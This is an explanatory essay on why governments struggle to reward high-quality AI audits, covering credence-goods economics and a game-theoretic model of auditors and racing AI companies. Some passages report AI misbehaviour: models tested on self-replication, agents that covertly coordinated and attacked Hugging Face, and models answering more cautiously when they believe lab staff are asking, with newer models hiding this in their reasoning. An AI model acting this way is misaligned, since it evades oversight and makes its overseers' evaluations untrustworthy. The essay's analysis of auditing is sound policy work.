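# Why governments struggle to incentivise AI auditing when they cannot tell high-quality audits from low-quality ones

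## What is an AI audit, and why would a government pay for one?

An AI audit is an outsider's assessment of an AI company or its systems against stated criteria. The criteria may come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own published promises. The auditor may be a firm, a charity, a university group or a public agency. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four British regulators, also counts checks that a company runs on itself, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to assessments by outsiders with deep access to the company's unpublished information.

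Most current interest is in "frontier" AI, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. Criminals might use such a system for cyberattacks or to build weapons. It might act in ways that nobody intended, thieves might copy it, and some users might come to harm by depending on it. Developers test for these risks, but they also want to release the product, and their safety teams face pressure to narrow tests or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outside auditor has no launch date to meet, but it usually has far less computing power and staff than the developer, and rarely more than a few weeks to do the work.

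### Three kinds of audit

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum sorts audits by what the auditor examines.

In a governance audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed the right procedures. The auditor reads policies, risk assessments and records of who approved what, and may check whether a person really reviews the system's recommendations before accepting them. The European Union's AI Act requires such checks for certain high-risk uses.

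An empirical audit measures what a system does from its inputs and outputs, without examining its internal workings. In a well-known example, the news organisation ProPublica audited COMPAS, a program that American courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Its reporters compared the program's predicted reoffending rates with the actual rates over the following two years, and reported racial bias. The developer replied that the program was fair under a different definition of fairness, so even a measured result can be disputed. In another audit, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority created simulated web users to find out whether gambling advertisements were reaching children.

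A technical audit looks inside the system to find out how and where it can fail. The auditor may examine the training data, the code and the goal the developers trained the system to pursue, interview the people who built it, and stress-test it.

The same product can call for all three kinds of audit. Suppose a social media platform uses software to remove hate speech. A governance auditor would compare the platform's definition of hate speech with the legal one and check when a human moderator steps in. An empirical auditor would set up fake accounts, post harmful, harmless and ambiguous messages, and record which ones the software removes. A technical auditor would study the examples used to train the software.

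Governance audits are generally the cheapest of the three and by far the most common in current regulation, but a company can have immaculate paperwork and a dangerous system. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), a paper on how governments might pay auditors, points out that only empirical and technical audits give direct evidence of what AI systems do. These audits are more expensive, seldom cover the newest systems, and require people with experience of AI at the scale at which OpenAI, Microsoft and Google build it. An empirical audit can show that something is wrong, but not usually why. Technical audits are the most demanding, because the auditor needs the company's cooperation to get inside the system, and the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum thought a deep one unnecessary in most settings.

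For the gravest risks of frontier AI, auditors can't wait to measure harm after it happens, so they rely on "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. Red-teaming can be done using only the system's inputs and outputs, like an empirical audit, but it shares the technical audit's aim of finding failures before they harm anyone.

### Who audits frontier AI today

METR, a non-profit research organisation, is one of the best-known auditors of frontier systems. It tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to see whether they could carry out a plan to copy themselves. According to Bova, the systems could not complete the plan but managed many of its steps. METR has since gone beyond testing models: it reviewed the methods, test results and description of safeguards in Anthropic's report on the risk that two of its Claude models might commit sabotage.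 Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first true frontier audits, though at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. Apollo Research, another specialist auditor, concentrates on whether models deceive the people who use or test them.

These are small organisations. At the start of 2026 METR had somewhere between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research perhaps 15 to 20, and Brundage and colleagues put the whole specialised workforce, government institutes included, at a few hundred people. (Some of the paper's co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so its case for more auditing is partly a case for their own trade. The headcount is still the most careful one on offer.)

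The demands on AI auditors are growing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of more capable AI, and proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. In the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reported that there is no standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. By that measure, a group of twenty cannot fully audit a large AI company.

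### The parties, and who pays

Any AI auditing scheme involves a government, auditors and AI companies. The government decides what the companies must achieve and which auditors may check them. Under a mandatory scheme, a company cannot release an advanced AI system until it has engaged an auditor.

Audits can be funded in several ways. Most of the money now comes from AI companies and philanthropic grants. In the most familiar arrangement, the audited company pays, as companies pay their accountants. But an auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to please the client, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become rubber stamps. A common fund would weaken that incentive. The whole industry might pay a levy into it, or a regulator might run it and choose the auditors. Insurers could also pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. There is little evidence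 on how well any of these alternatives works, and Brundage and colleagues decline to recommend one.

The remaining possibility is that the government pays, either covering the whole audit or adding to what the company pays. A government can order companies to buy audits, but in Bova's model their fees may not cover the cost of doing the job well. An auditor has to invest in tools and talent before it can find anything in the newest systems, and the model assumes that this costs more than companies will pay for. Otherwise, good auditors would already be plentiful. A company needs a completed audit to release its product, and a cheap one is enough for that. Much of the benefit of a thorough audit goes to people outside the company, who are spared an accident.

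That assumption can be challenged. Brundage and colleagues expect investors, insurers and large customers to favour companies that pass demanding audits. The more this happens, the more the gap will shrink and the less reason governments will have to fill it. But they are describing a market they hope to build. Participation is currently voluntary, and only a few developers take part in any depth.

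### Why governments look to private auditors

A government could also employ its own inspectors. The best-known argument for using private ones is *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and now at Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Clark and Hadfield argue that regulators write rules more slowly than AI changes, and have less money and fewer engineers than industry. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation, which supplied most of the federal money for computer science, spent about $6 billion on all the sciences, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Industry has the expertise, but if it sets its own rules, people the public can't vote out decide how much risk is acceptable.

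Their remedy is for the government to set the outcomes and for private bodies, which they call private regulators, to compete to find the best methods of achieving them. Each private regulator needs a government licence to operate. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. The government then oversees the private regulators instead of every company, which might mean overseeing 5 or 10 organisations rather than 1,000. If a private regulator performs badly, the government can suspend or revoke its licence. Besides auditing, private regulators can impose requirements and collect fines, but checking on companies is central to their work.

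*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) later worked through the example of somebody using a frontier model to help make a biological weapon. The government would first announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. Experts would then judge licence applicants against a general principle, roughly that a developer's model can withstand the best available attempts to extract such help. As knowledge improved, the experts would tighten the principle or replace parts of it with measurable targets. Hadfield and Clark hope that the prospect of steady business would draw investors and engineers into auditing, as the prospect of profit draws them into AI.

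Clark and Hadfield acknowledge weaknesses in their proposal. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they are unlikely to provide enough business for several rival regulators. A private regulator might also help its clients cheat in order to win their business. Clark and Hadfield answer that the government must track results and be ready to withdraw licences.

In this scheme, private regulators compete on price and efficiency but not on quality, because the licence is supposed to guarantee quality. This is plausible where outcomes are visible. For example, a government can count road accidents and see whether cars under one regulator crash more often than the rest. With a frontier model, the outcome that matters most may be a disaster that has not happened, and a year without one could be due to excellent auditing or to luck. If the government cannot tell which, the licence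 guarantees very little, and competition on price will favour the regulators that spend least on auditing.

### Four ideas from game theory

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) asked how the regulatory markets proposal would work if governments could not tell high-quality audits from low-quality ones. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

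The detection rate is the probability that an auditor finds unsafe behaviour when it is there. A high-quality auditor has paid for the staff, tools and access needed to find unsafe behaviour in the newest systems. A low-quality auditor has not, and finds little or nothing. In the model's main illustrations, the high-quality auditor has a detection rate of 0.6 and the low-quality auditor has a rate of 0.

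Deterrence means that a company behaves safely because it expects to lose by doing otherwise. Suppose, using invented figures, that skipping safety work gains a company $10 million if the auditor misses it and costs the company $10 million if the auditor detects it. With a detection rate of *p*, the average gain in millions is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*. This is negative when *p* is above 0.5, which gives the company reason to be careful. At a detection rate of 0.6, it would lose $2 million on average by cutting corners, while at a rate of 0 it would gain the full $10 million. In the model, the penalty for a company that the auditor catches is having to slow its development, which may make it lose the race to market.

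An equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. If every AI company is cutting corners, a company that becomes careful by itself falls behind and gains nothing, so they may all carry on even though they would all prefer that everyone took care. Everyone taking care can also be an equilibrium, if the risk of a disaster is high enough to deter any one company from cutting corners. A good enough auditor can move an industry from the bad equilibrium to the good one.

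The last idea is reasoning backwards, which game theorists call backward induction. When one side moves first and the other responds, the first should begin by working out the response. In the model, the auditor moves first by choosing whether to invest in quality. The companies see its choice and then decide how careful to be. Where a high detection rate is enough to deter them, they will behave well if the auditor invests and badly if it does not. The auditor will then choose whichever option leaves it with more money, which depends on how the government pays.

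In the model, companies can see which auditors have invested, but the government cannot. It therefore cannot pay only those auditors and would need some other basis for payment.

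## Why is a good audit hard to tell from a bad one?

Economists have long studied buyers who know less about quality than sellers do, usually in markets for used cars, repairs and medical treatment. Their work explains much of why governments struggle to tell good AI audits from bad ones.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the market for used cars. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so good cars and lemons sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and most of the cars on sale are lemons.

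The market can even disappear. In an example adapted from Akerlof, used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only the owners of cars worth less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of cars worth more than that withdraw, and the average car on offer is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At every price, the average car on offer is worth less to a buyer than the price, so nobody trades.

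A thorough audit costs more to produce than a superficial one, so a single price for both favours the superficial auditor. Audits are in one respect a harder case than cars, because a car is already good or bad when it leaves the factory, while an auditor chooses whether to pay for skilled staff and tools. If the price doesn't cover that cost, there may never be any good auditors. Akerlof also noticed that when buyers judge by the average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. An excellent AI auditor therefore improves the reputation of all AI auditors, including careless ones.

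Akerlof listed some ways markets cope with uncertainty about quality. A guarantee makes the seller bear the cost of defects. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying something else. A licence certifies that a doctor or a barber has reached a certain level of skill. Guarantees and brand names work only if the buyer eventually discovers the defect. Someone who buys a used car can do so by driving it, but someone who buys an audit may never find out that it was bad. Licences work only if the licensing body can test for skill.

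### Credence goods

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality the buyer has to take on trust even afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with purchases that are easier to judge. Buyers already know what petrol is like, and they can judge clothes by inspecting them before paying and wine by drinking it.

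Economists use the term "credence good" in two senses. In the first, the customer does not know what he needs but can tell whether the service worked. A driver whose car runs again after a repair knows the mechanic did enough, but not whether half the new parts were unnecessary. In the second, the customer knows what she wants but cannot tell whether she got it. A shopper who wants tuna from boats that spare dolphins cannot tell from the taste how it was caught.

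AI audits involve both difficulties. The government does not know how much testing a new system needs, and must rely on the advice of an auditor that also sells the testing. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, describe this bundling of advice and service as crucial to the original theory. The government also cannot see afterwards how thorough the testing was. A car owner can tell that a repair was inadequate if the car still doesn't start, but the report from an inadequate audit looks the same as the report from a thorough one.

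Experts do exploit their customers' ignorance. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that the general population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives, and an experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the way. Those customers got too much service, but with audits the greater danger is too little, since a light audit saves the auditor money and rarely upsets the company.

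Dulleck and colleagues tested several remedies in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants playing buyers and sellers. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, or check which service they had received, made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied too little. Liability, a rule that sellers had to provide enough to solve the buyer's problem, did work. The experimenters could impose this rule because they knew what each buyer needed. A government doesn't have that knowledge of an AI system, so it would need some way to discover what auditors had missed before it could hold them liable.

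### Ability and effort

A government may not know how capable its auditor is and, separately, may not know how hard the auditor worked. The model by Bova and colleagues concerns the first problem. In the model, an auditor that has invested in staff and tools has a higher detection rate in every audit it does.

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026), a theoretical paper on financial auditing, models an auditor that decides how much work to put into each job, where more work costs more. Half of the projects it examines are bad. The auditor never objects to a good project, and its probability of noticing a bad one equals its effort, on a scale from 0 to 1. It passes 70% of projects at an effort of 0.6 and 90% at an effort of 0.2, so an auditor that works less issues more clean reports. Because nobody can see the effort, the auditor has little reason to make any unless somebody might check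 its work and penalise it.

An inspector could assess an auditor's staff and tools once a year, because ability changes slowly, but the effort an auditor puts in can change with every job. A firm with excellent engineers might give them two days for work that needs a month, and an inspection of the firm's credentials would not reveal the shortfall.

Bova and colleagues assume that AI companies can see an auditor's quality. This is plausible, because companies can watch the auditor work and know which tests it runs, what documents it requests and whether its questions are good. The government mostly sees the report. It could ask the companies which auditors are best, but a company that is cutting corners has an incentive to praise an auditor that failed to notice.

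### How much can a government learn from clean reports?

A clean report, in which the auditor reports no unsafe behaviour, can mean either that the company is safe or that the auditor failed to find the danger.

Suppose that 30% of companies are unsafe. A high-quality auditor detects 60% of the unsafe companies it audits, a low-quality auditor detects none, and neither raises false alarms. The high-quality auditor finds unsafe behaviour in 18% of its audits (0.3 × 0.6) and issues a clean report in the other 82%. The low-quality auditor always issues a clean report.

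A single clean report is therefore weak evidence about the company. A clean report from a high-quality auditor raises the probability that the company is safe from 70% to 85% (0.70 ÷ 0.82), while one from a low-quality auditor leaves it at 70%.

A clean report is also weak evidence about the auditor. If the government starts with even odds that an auditor is low-quality, each clean report multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.22. The odds are 2.7 to 1 after five clean reports and about 7 to 1 after ten, and they take 16 to pass 20 to 1. Even then the auditor could be high-quality, because about 4% of high-quality auditors would start with 16 clean reports by chance. A single finding would show that the auditor is high-quality, since the low-quality auditor in this example never makes one. But a high-quality auditor would need between five and six audits, on average, to make its first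 finding.

In some ways, the example understates the government's difficulty. It assumes that the 16 audits cover 16 different companies, but few companies work at the frontier of AI. If the auditor instead examines one company 16 times, and that company is safe and never changes its practices, all 16 reports will be clean whether the auditor is good or bad, so the odds rise only to about 1.4 to 1. With five such companies, repeated audits could never raise the odds above 6 to 1.

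The example also excludes false alarms. If a low-quality auditor reported a problem in 18% of its audits, chosen at random, its proportion of clean reports would match the high-quality auditor's. The government would have to investigate the alarms to tell the two apart.

Clean reports become less informative as unsafe companies become rarer, or as the high-quality auditor's detection rate falls:

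| Unsafe share of the high-quality auditor's clients | Its detection rate | Its clean reports | Clean reports in a row needed to reach 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 | 82% | 16 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 94% | 49 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 97% | 99 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 99.4% | 498 |
| 0% | 0.6 | 100% | No number is enough |

The bottom row can arise even in an industry full of companies willing to cut corners. In the model by Bova and colleagues, some companies follow a conditional strategy of developing safely only when their auditor is high-quality. If every company does this, the high-quality auditor finds no problems because its clients are all safe, and the low-quality auditor finds none because it can't detect that its clients are all unsafe. Both auditors therefore issue clean reports every time. Each report multiplies the odds that an auditor is high-quality by exactly 1, so a government that started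 with even odds would still have even odds after a thousand reports.

The two records are identical, although one auditor has made its clients safe and the other has done nothing. Even a weaker version of this effect makes the auditors harder to tell apart. If the presence of a high-quality auditor cuts the share of unsafe clients from 30% to 5%, the government needs 99 clean reports to distinguish them instead of 16.

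Real companies are unlikely to respond so perfectly, and they also make honest mistakes that a good auditor can find. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety problems when testing frontier systems before release, and that the developers then fixed them. Such findings are good evidence of an auditor's ability, but a lack of them is poor evidence of incompetence, because the auditors that best deter corner-cutting will have the fewest problems to report.

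### Why AI makes the problem worse

All auditing has some of these difficulties, but several features of AI add to them.

In a profession with agreed procedures, an outsider can at least check whether an auditor followed them, but AI auditing has few such procedures. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, pointed out that nobody had settled whether an auditor should examine the training data, the testing procedures or the way managers run the company. It was also unclear whether a pass mark should be 50%, 80% or 81%. More than two years later, Krywko could still find no standard for a rigorous audit. Several bodies have begun to certify individual auditors, but this does not solve the problem. Faveri and colleagues feared that these bodies would compete by making their training cheaper and quicker.

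A detailed legal requirement may not help either if it covers the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An auditor could fully comply with such a law and still do little for job applicants.

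The tests are also unreliable. Many auditors use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The review found widespread weaknesses in "construct validity", which is whether a test measures what it is supposed to. For example, a "safety" benchmark may really measure how often a model refuses to answer. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, only 16% of the benchmark papers in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 27% of the benchmarks, at least part of the sample was chosen because it was convenient to collect.

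*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks by mixing their questions and scoring methods. Changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the questions. The best and worst models were fairly easy to identify, but the ranking of those in between was unstable. The benchmarks worked reasonably well for concrete harms but badly where the harm depended on context or a value judgment. Two honest auditors could therefore test the same model and disagree, while a careless or dishonest one could choose the scoring method that gave the client the best result. A government that saw only the scores would have trouble telling an honest disagreement from a bad audit.

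Models may also behave differently when they are being examined. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported an experiment that gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of an AI laboratory. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning did not, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve the problem.

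### What auditors can see, and what they can publish

Even a skilled auditor may not get enough access to audit a system well. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes the limits of "black-box" access, which only lets an auditor give the system inputs and read its outputs. The auditor cannot examine the model separately from the filters around it, so it may not know whether the model is safe or a filter is blocking the model's worst answers. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

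"White-box" access lets the auditor use the system's internal workings to design stronger attacks, or train the model further to see whether it has harmful abilities that it does not normally show. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the company's own test results, which help the auditor decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the auditor's access and methods.

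As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had only the access available to ordinary users. Some government institutes had seen more, including internal documents and models' written reasoning, but access to models' inner workings remained very limited. Poor access narrows the gap between what good and bad auditors can detect. If it cut the high-quality auditor's detection rate from 0.6 to 0.2, the government in the worked example would need 49 clean reports to reach the same confidence. It also gives every auditor an excuse for missing a problem, whether or not the auditor tried to find it.

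The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A government that measured access by the number of files handed over could badly misjudge how much useful access an auditor had.

Much of the information that would help a government judge an audit is confidential. Brundage and colleagues found that companies usually arrange outside assessments under individual contracts whose terms even regulators rarely see. The safety documents companies publish for new models often omit the evaluators' methods and sometimes their names. Companies can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results become public.

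Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model could help someone make a weapon might also help them make it. But it is hard to check that a company withholds only what it should. Under Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators at Anthropic, the company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material from their reports, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects such decisions to depend on politics and commerce. Confidentiality is probably the easiest of these obstacles for a government to reduce, because it could require the full report for itself even if the public saw a shorter one, though it would still need people who could understand the report.

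### Rare harms and fast-changing systems

Everyday AI failures are common enough to provide some evidence about auditors, but the gravest dangers are too rare. If 1% of companies have a particular catastrophic flaw, the government in the worked example needs 498 clean reports, far more than the frontier AI industry is likely to produce in any useful period. An auditor's success with common faults is only a rough guide to its skill with rare ones, because a team that is good at finding false medical advice may be bad at detecting whether a model can sabotage its developer.

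Harm may also appear long after the audit. By then the company may have changed the model, or customers may be using it in a way that nobody tested. The auditor can say, perhaps correctly, that the danger was not there during the audit.

Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Most assessments are still one-off, and companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders a chance to reassess the risk. Auditors' methods go out of date too. An auditor that issues four reports a year would need four years to accumulate the 16 in the worked example. By then, its skill with the first year's systems might matter little, and its record might describe tools, staff and systems that have since been replaced.

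### Could the most expensive audits be easy to recognise?

Governments have some hope of telling good auditors from bad ones, because the staff and computing power that a good audit needs are hard to hide or fake. An auditor cannot properly test whether a new model would help somebody build a biological weapon without people who know biology, or study the internal workings of a large model without engineers and considerable computing power. Chiodo's rule that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team suggests the simple check of comparing the two staff lists.

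The low-quality auditor in the model by Bova and colleagues has not invested in testing the newest systems. A government inspector with some technical training could probably recognise such a firm, so the assumption that governments cannot tell low-quality auditors from high-quality ones is too strong in extreme cases. It is more realistic when both firms are well staffed but one has fallen a year behind on the latest systems.

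Financial auditing offers some evidence that buyers can recognise expertise. *Heterogeneity in Expertise in a Credence Goods Setting* examined the American operations of the four largest accounting firms. Clients paid more for audit partners who specialised in their industry, even when the audit was simple. The specialists' clients were less likely to have to correct their published accounts later, but only when the audit was difficult. Frontier AI audits are difficult, so expertise should matter a great deal. But the benefit was measurable in accounting because companies publish corrections to their accounts, and AI has no comparable record of what auditors missed.

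Visible resources also show only what an auditor can do. The same engineers and computers can produce a careful audit or a hurried one. If the government paid auditors according to their staff and equipment, an auditor could acquire both and then use them mostly for more profitable work.

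## What happens if every auditor is paid the same?

The simplest way for a government to support AI auditing is to pay every auditor the same sum for each company it audits, whatever the auditor reports. Bova and colleagues use basic arithmetic to show why this flat payment would not improve audits.

In the model, each auditor first chooses whether to be high-quality or low-quality. Without government help, a high-quality auditor loses money and a low-quality auditor breaks even. The model represents this with net profits of −1 and 0 for each company audited, which are not estimates in dollars.

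If the government adds a flat payment of *g*, the high-quality auditor makes *g* − 1 and the low-quality auditor makes *g*. With a payment of 1.2, they make 0.2 and 1.2, and with a payment of 100, they make 99 and 100. The low-quality auditor always makes 1 more, so an auditor that cares only about money will never invest in quality.

Any payment above 1 makes careful auditing profitable, so a high-quality auditor that would have closed can stay in business. But it would make even more money by dismissing its best engineers and running fewer tests. Spending more on the scheme would not remove that incentive.

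Auditors would still have a reason to be careless even if careful auditing were profitable. For example, careful auditors might make a profit of 2 while careless ones make 3. To change the auditor's choice, the payment has to depend on something that differs between careful and careless auditors, such as the dangers they find or miss.

There is still a good case for flat payments, because paying more for favourable results would give auditors a reason to report them. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor's pay should never depend on the result of the audit, and AEF-1, the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluations, contains the same rule. But the rule also means that an auditor that finds a serious danger earns no more than one that never looked for any.

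### Why a careful audit may earn less

The argument depends on the gap in profits being real, and part of the case for that gap is the cost of an audit. *Required Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, summarises public comments on AI audits. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, listed the main expenses as computing power, test data, and experts in the technology, the law and the setting where people will use the system. A US Chamber of Commerce group put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Another commenter replied that this is modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Both may be right, but an expense that is small for a large developer could ruin an auditor with 20 staff.

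A recent investigation gives an idea of what thorough work costs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to communicate with each other and attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the incident. They had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long. AI agents did much of the reading, using an estimated $400,000 or so of credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR took no payment.

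That is about $67,000 a day for computing, excluding salaries. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and an investigation of an extraordinary incident is not a routine audit. Even so, three people used as much money's worth of computing in six days as the Chamber of Commerce group expected a whole audit to cost. A low-quality auditor could have read a few dozen of the records and written a report for little more than the cost of its staff's time.

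The analysis used $400,000 of computing and was still not fully reliable. The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. The agents also ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its output was deceptive. More human checking would have made the work slower and more expensive.

A company that chooses its own auditor can also look for one that is likely to be lenient, a practice known as "opinion shopping". Casper and colleagues warn that this can start a race to the bottom, in which auditors become less and less rigorous to win clients. Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to auditors they think will judge them favourably. A careful auditor could then have higher costs and lower fees.

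An auditor can feel this pressure without making a corrupt bargain. Rules in other professions often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were five frontier AI companies paying equal fees would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that the frontier industry may be too small for the usual limits.

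Companies have influence even over auditors that charge nothing, because they control access to their systems. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for METR to investigate, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the investigators could say whether anything important was missing. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that it worried companies might stop inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Other auditors probably face the same pressure, though few admit it. A flat government payment would not relieve this pressure, because auditors would still fear losing access.

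Flat payments could even make opinion shopping more profitable. The model assigns auditors to companies, but suppose companies choose their own auditors, and a lenient auditor attracts three clients while a strict one attracts one. With a flat payment of 1.2 per client, the lenient auditor makes 3.6 and the strict one makes 0.2.

The gap might be smaller than this suggests. Bova and colleagues concede that new auditing methods may be cheap for some kinds of AI, and that companies may pay extra for a prestigious auditor if it helps them win users' trust. The evidence that careful work is expensive is fairly strong, but the evidence on what companies would pay for it is much weaker because so few of them have had to buy it.

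### The race between companies

An auditor's quality matters in the model because it affects how AI companies behave. The model of company behaviour comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), whose lead author also worked on the auditing model. In the simplest version, two companies race to develop a powerful AI system, and the winner takes a large prize.

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and a careful company needs 100 periods to reach it, so the prize is worth 100 per period. Safety work costs 1 per period. A company that skips the safety work moves 1.5 times as fast and finishes in about 67 periods, which makes the prize worth 150 per period. But it has a 60% risk of disaster, meaning a setback that wipes out the company's own gains but need not be a catastrophe for anyone else.

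With no effective auditor, the race can go in three ways:

- If both companies are safe, each has an even chance of the prize. That is worth 50 per period, or 49 after the cost of safety.
- If both are unsafe, each has an even chance of a prize worth 150, but only a 40% chance of avoiding disaster. Each gets 30 on average.
- If one is safe and the other is not, the unsafe company finishes first and has a 40% chance of keeping its 150, for an average of 60. The safe company pays for its safety work and wins nothing, so it gets −1.

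Each company therefore does better by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Against a safe rival it gets 60 instead of 49, and against an unsafe rival it gets 30 instead of −1. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies cut corners and get 30 each, although they would get 49 each if both were safe.

The figure of −1 depends on the harsh assumption that the safe company gets nothing even when its faster rival suffers a disaster. If the safe company could take the prize in those cases, it would average 59. A company facing an unsafe rival would then prefer to be safe, and the likely result would be one safe company and one unsafe one. The assumption suits markets where the first company to arrive captures the customers for good, but it is less convincing where a public failure would send them to a competitor.

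### What a good auditor changes

Now suppose a high-quality auditor with a detection rate of 0.6 audits both companies. If the auditor catches a company cutting corners, that company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe company.

An unsafe company racing against a safe one has a 40% chance of escaping detection, in which case it expects 60, as before. This adds 24 to its average. If the auditor catches it, it moves at half its rival's speed and has a one in three chance of winning a prize worth 100. This adds another 20 (0.6 × 33.3), for a total of 44. Its safe rival now wins two thirds of the races in which the auditor catches the unsafe company, which is worth 40, or 39 after the cost of safety.

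| A company's choice | Its rival's choice | Average with a low-quality auditor | Average with a high-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 25.2 |

With the high-quality auditor, a company does better by being safe, whether its rival is safe (a payoff of 49 rather than 44) or unsafe (39 rather than 25.2). The biggest change is in the payoff to a safe company with an unsafe rival, which rises from −1 to 39. The auditor deters corner-cutting partly by lowering its payoff, but even more by giving safe companies a reasonable chance of winning.

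With these figures, this works only if the detection rate is above about 0.43. If poor access cut the high-quality auditor's detection rate to 0.2, a company with a safe rival would get about 55 by cutting corners and 49 by being careful. The auditor's spending on good staff and tools would then not deter any company from cutting corners.

The penalty matters too. If a caught company only had to slow down to the speed of a safe one, cutting corners against a safe rival would bring in 54, which is again more than 49. Banning caught companies from the race would cut that to 24, but Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could do it, noting that Microsoft has faced legal action for anti-competitive behaviour and still operates in the same markets. They compromise on a penalty that slows caught companies to half speed.

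Companies in the model can always be safe, always be unsafe, or follow the conditional strategy, in which their choice depends on their auditor's quality. With the figures in the table, the conditional strategy is the best of the three.

The table also helps to explain opinion shopping. In the model, both companies face the same kind of auditor, and each gets 49 with a high-quality auditor but 30 with a low-quality one. But suppose one company could switch to a low-quality auditor while its rival stayed safe. It could then cut corners and get 60 instead of 49, a gain of 11 per period. The rival would get −1 and would soon want a low-quality auditor as well. An AI company can therefore sincerely support strict audits for the whole industry while looking for a lenient auditor for itself.

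### The dilemma zone

Whether companies face this conflict depends on the risk of disaster, *r*, and the speed advantage from cutting corners, *s*.

Ignoring the small cost of safety, each company gets 50 if both are safe and 50 × *s* × (1 − *r*) if both are unsafe, where *s* is the speed advantage and *r* is the risk. Both companies are therefore better off being safe when *s*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *r* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the risk must be above 0.33.

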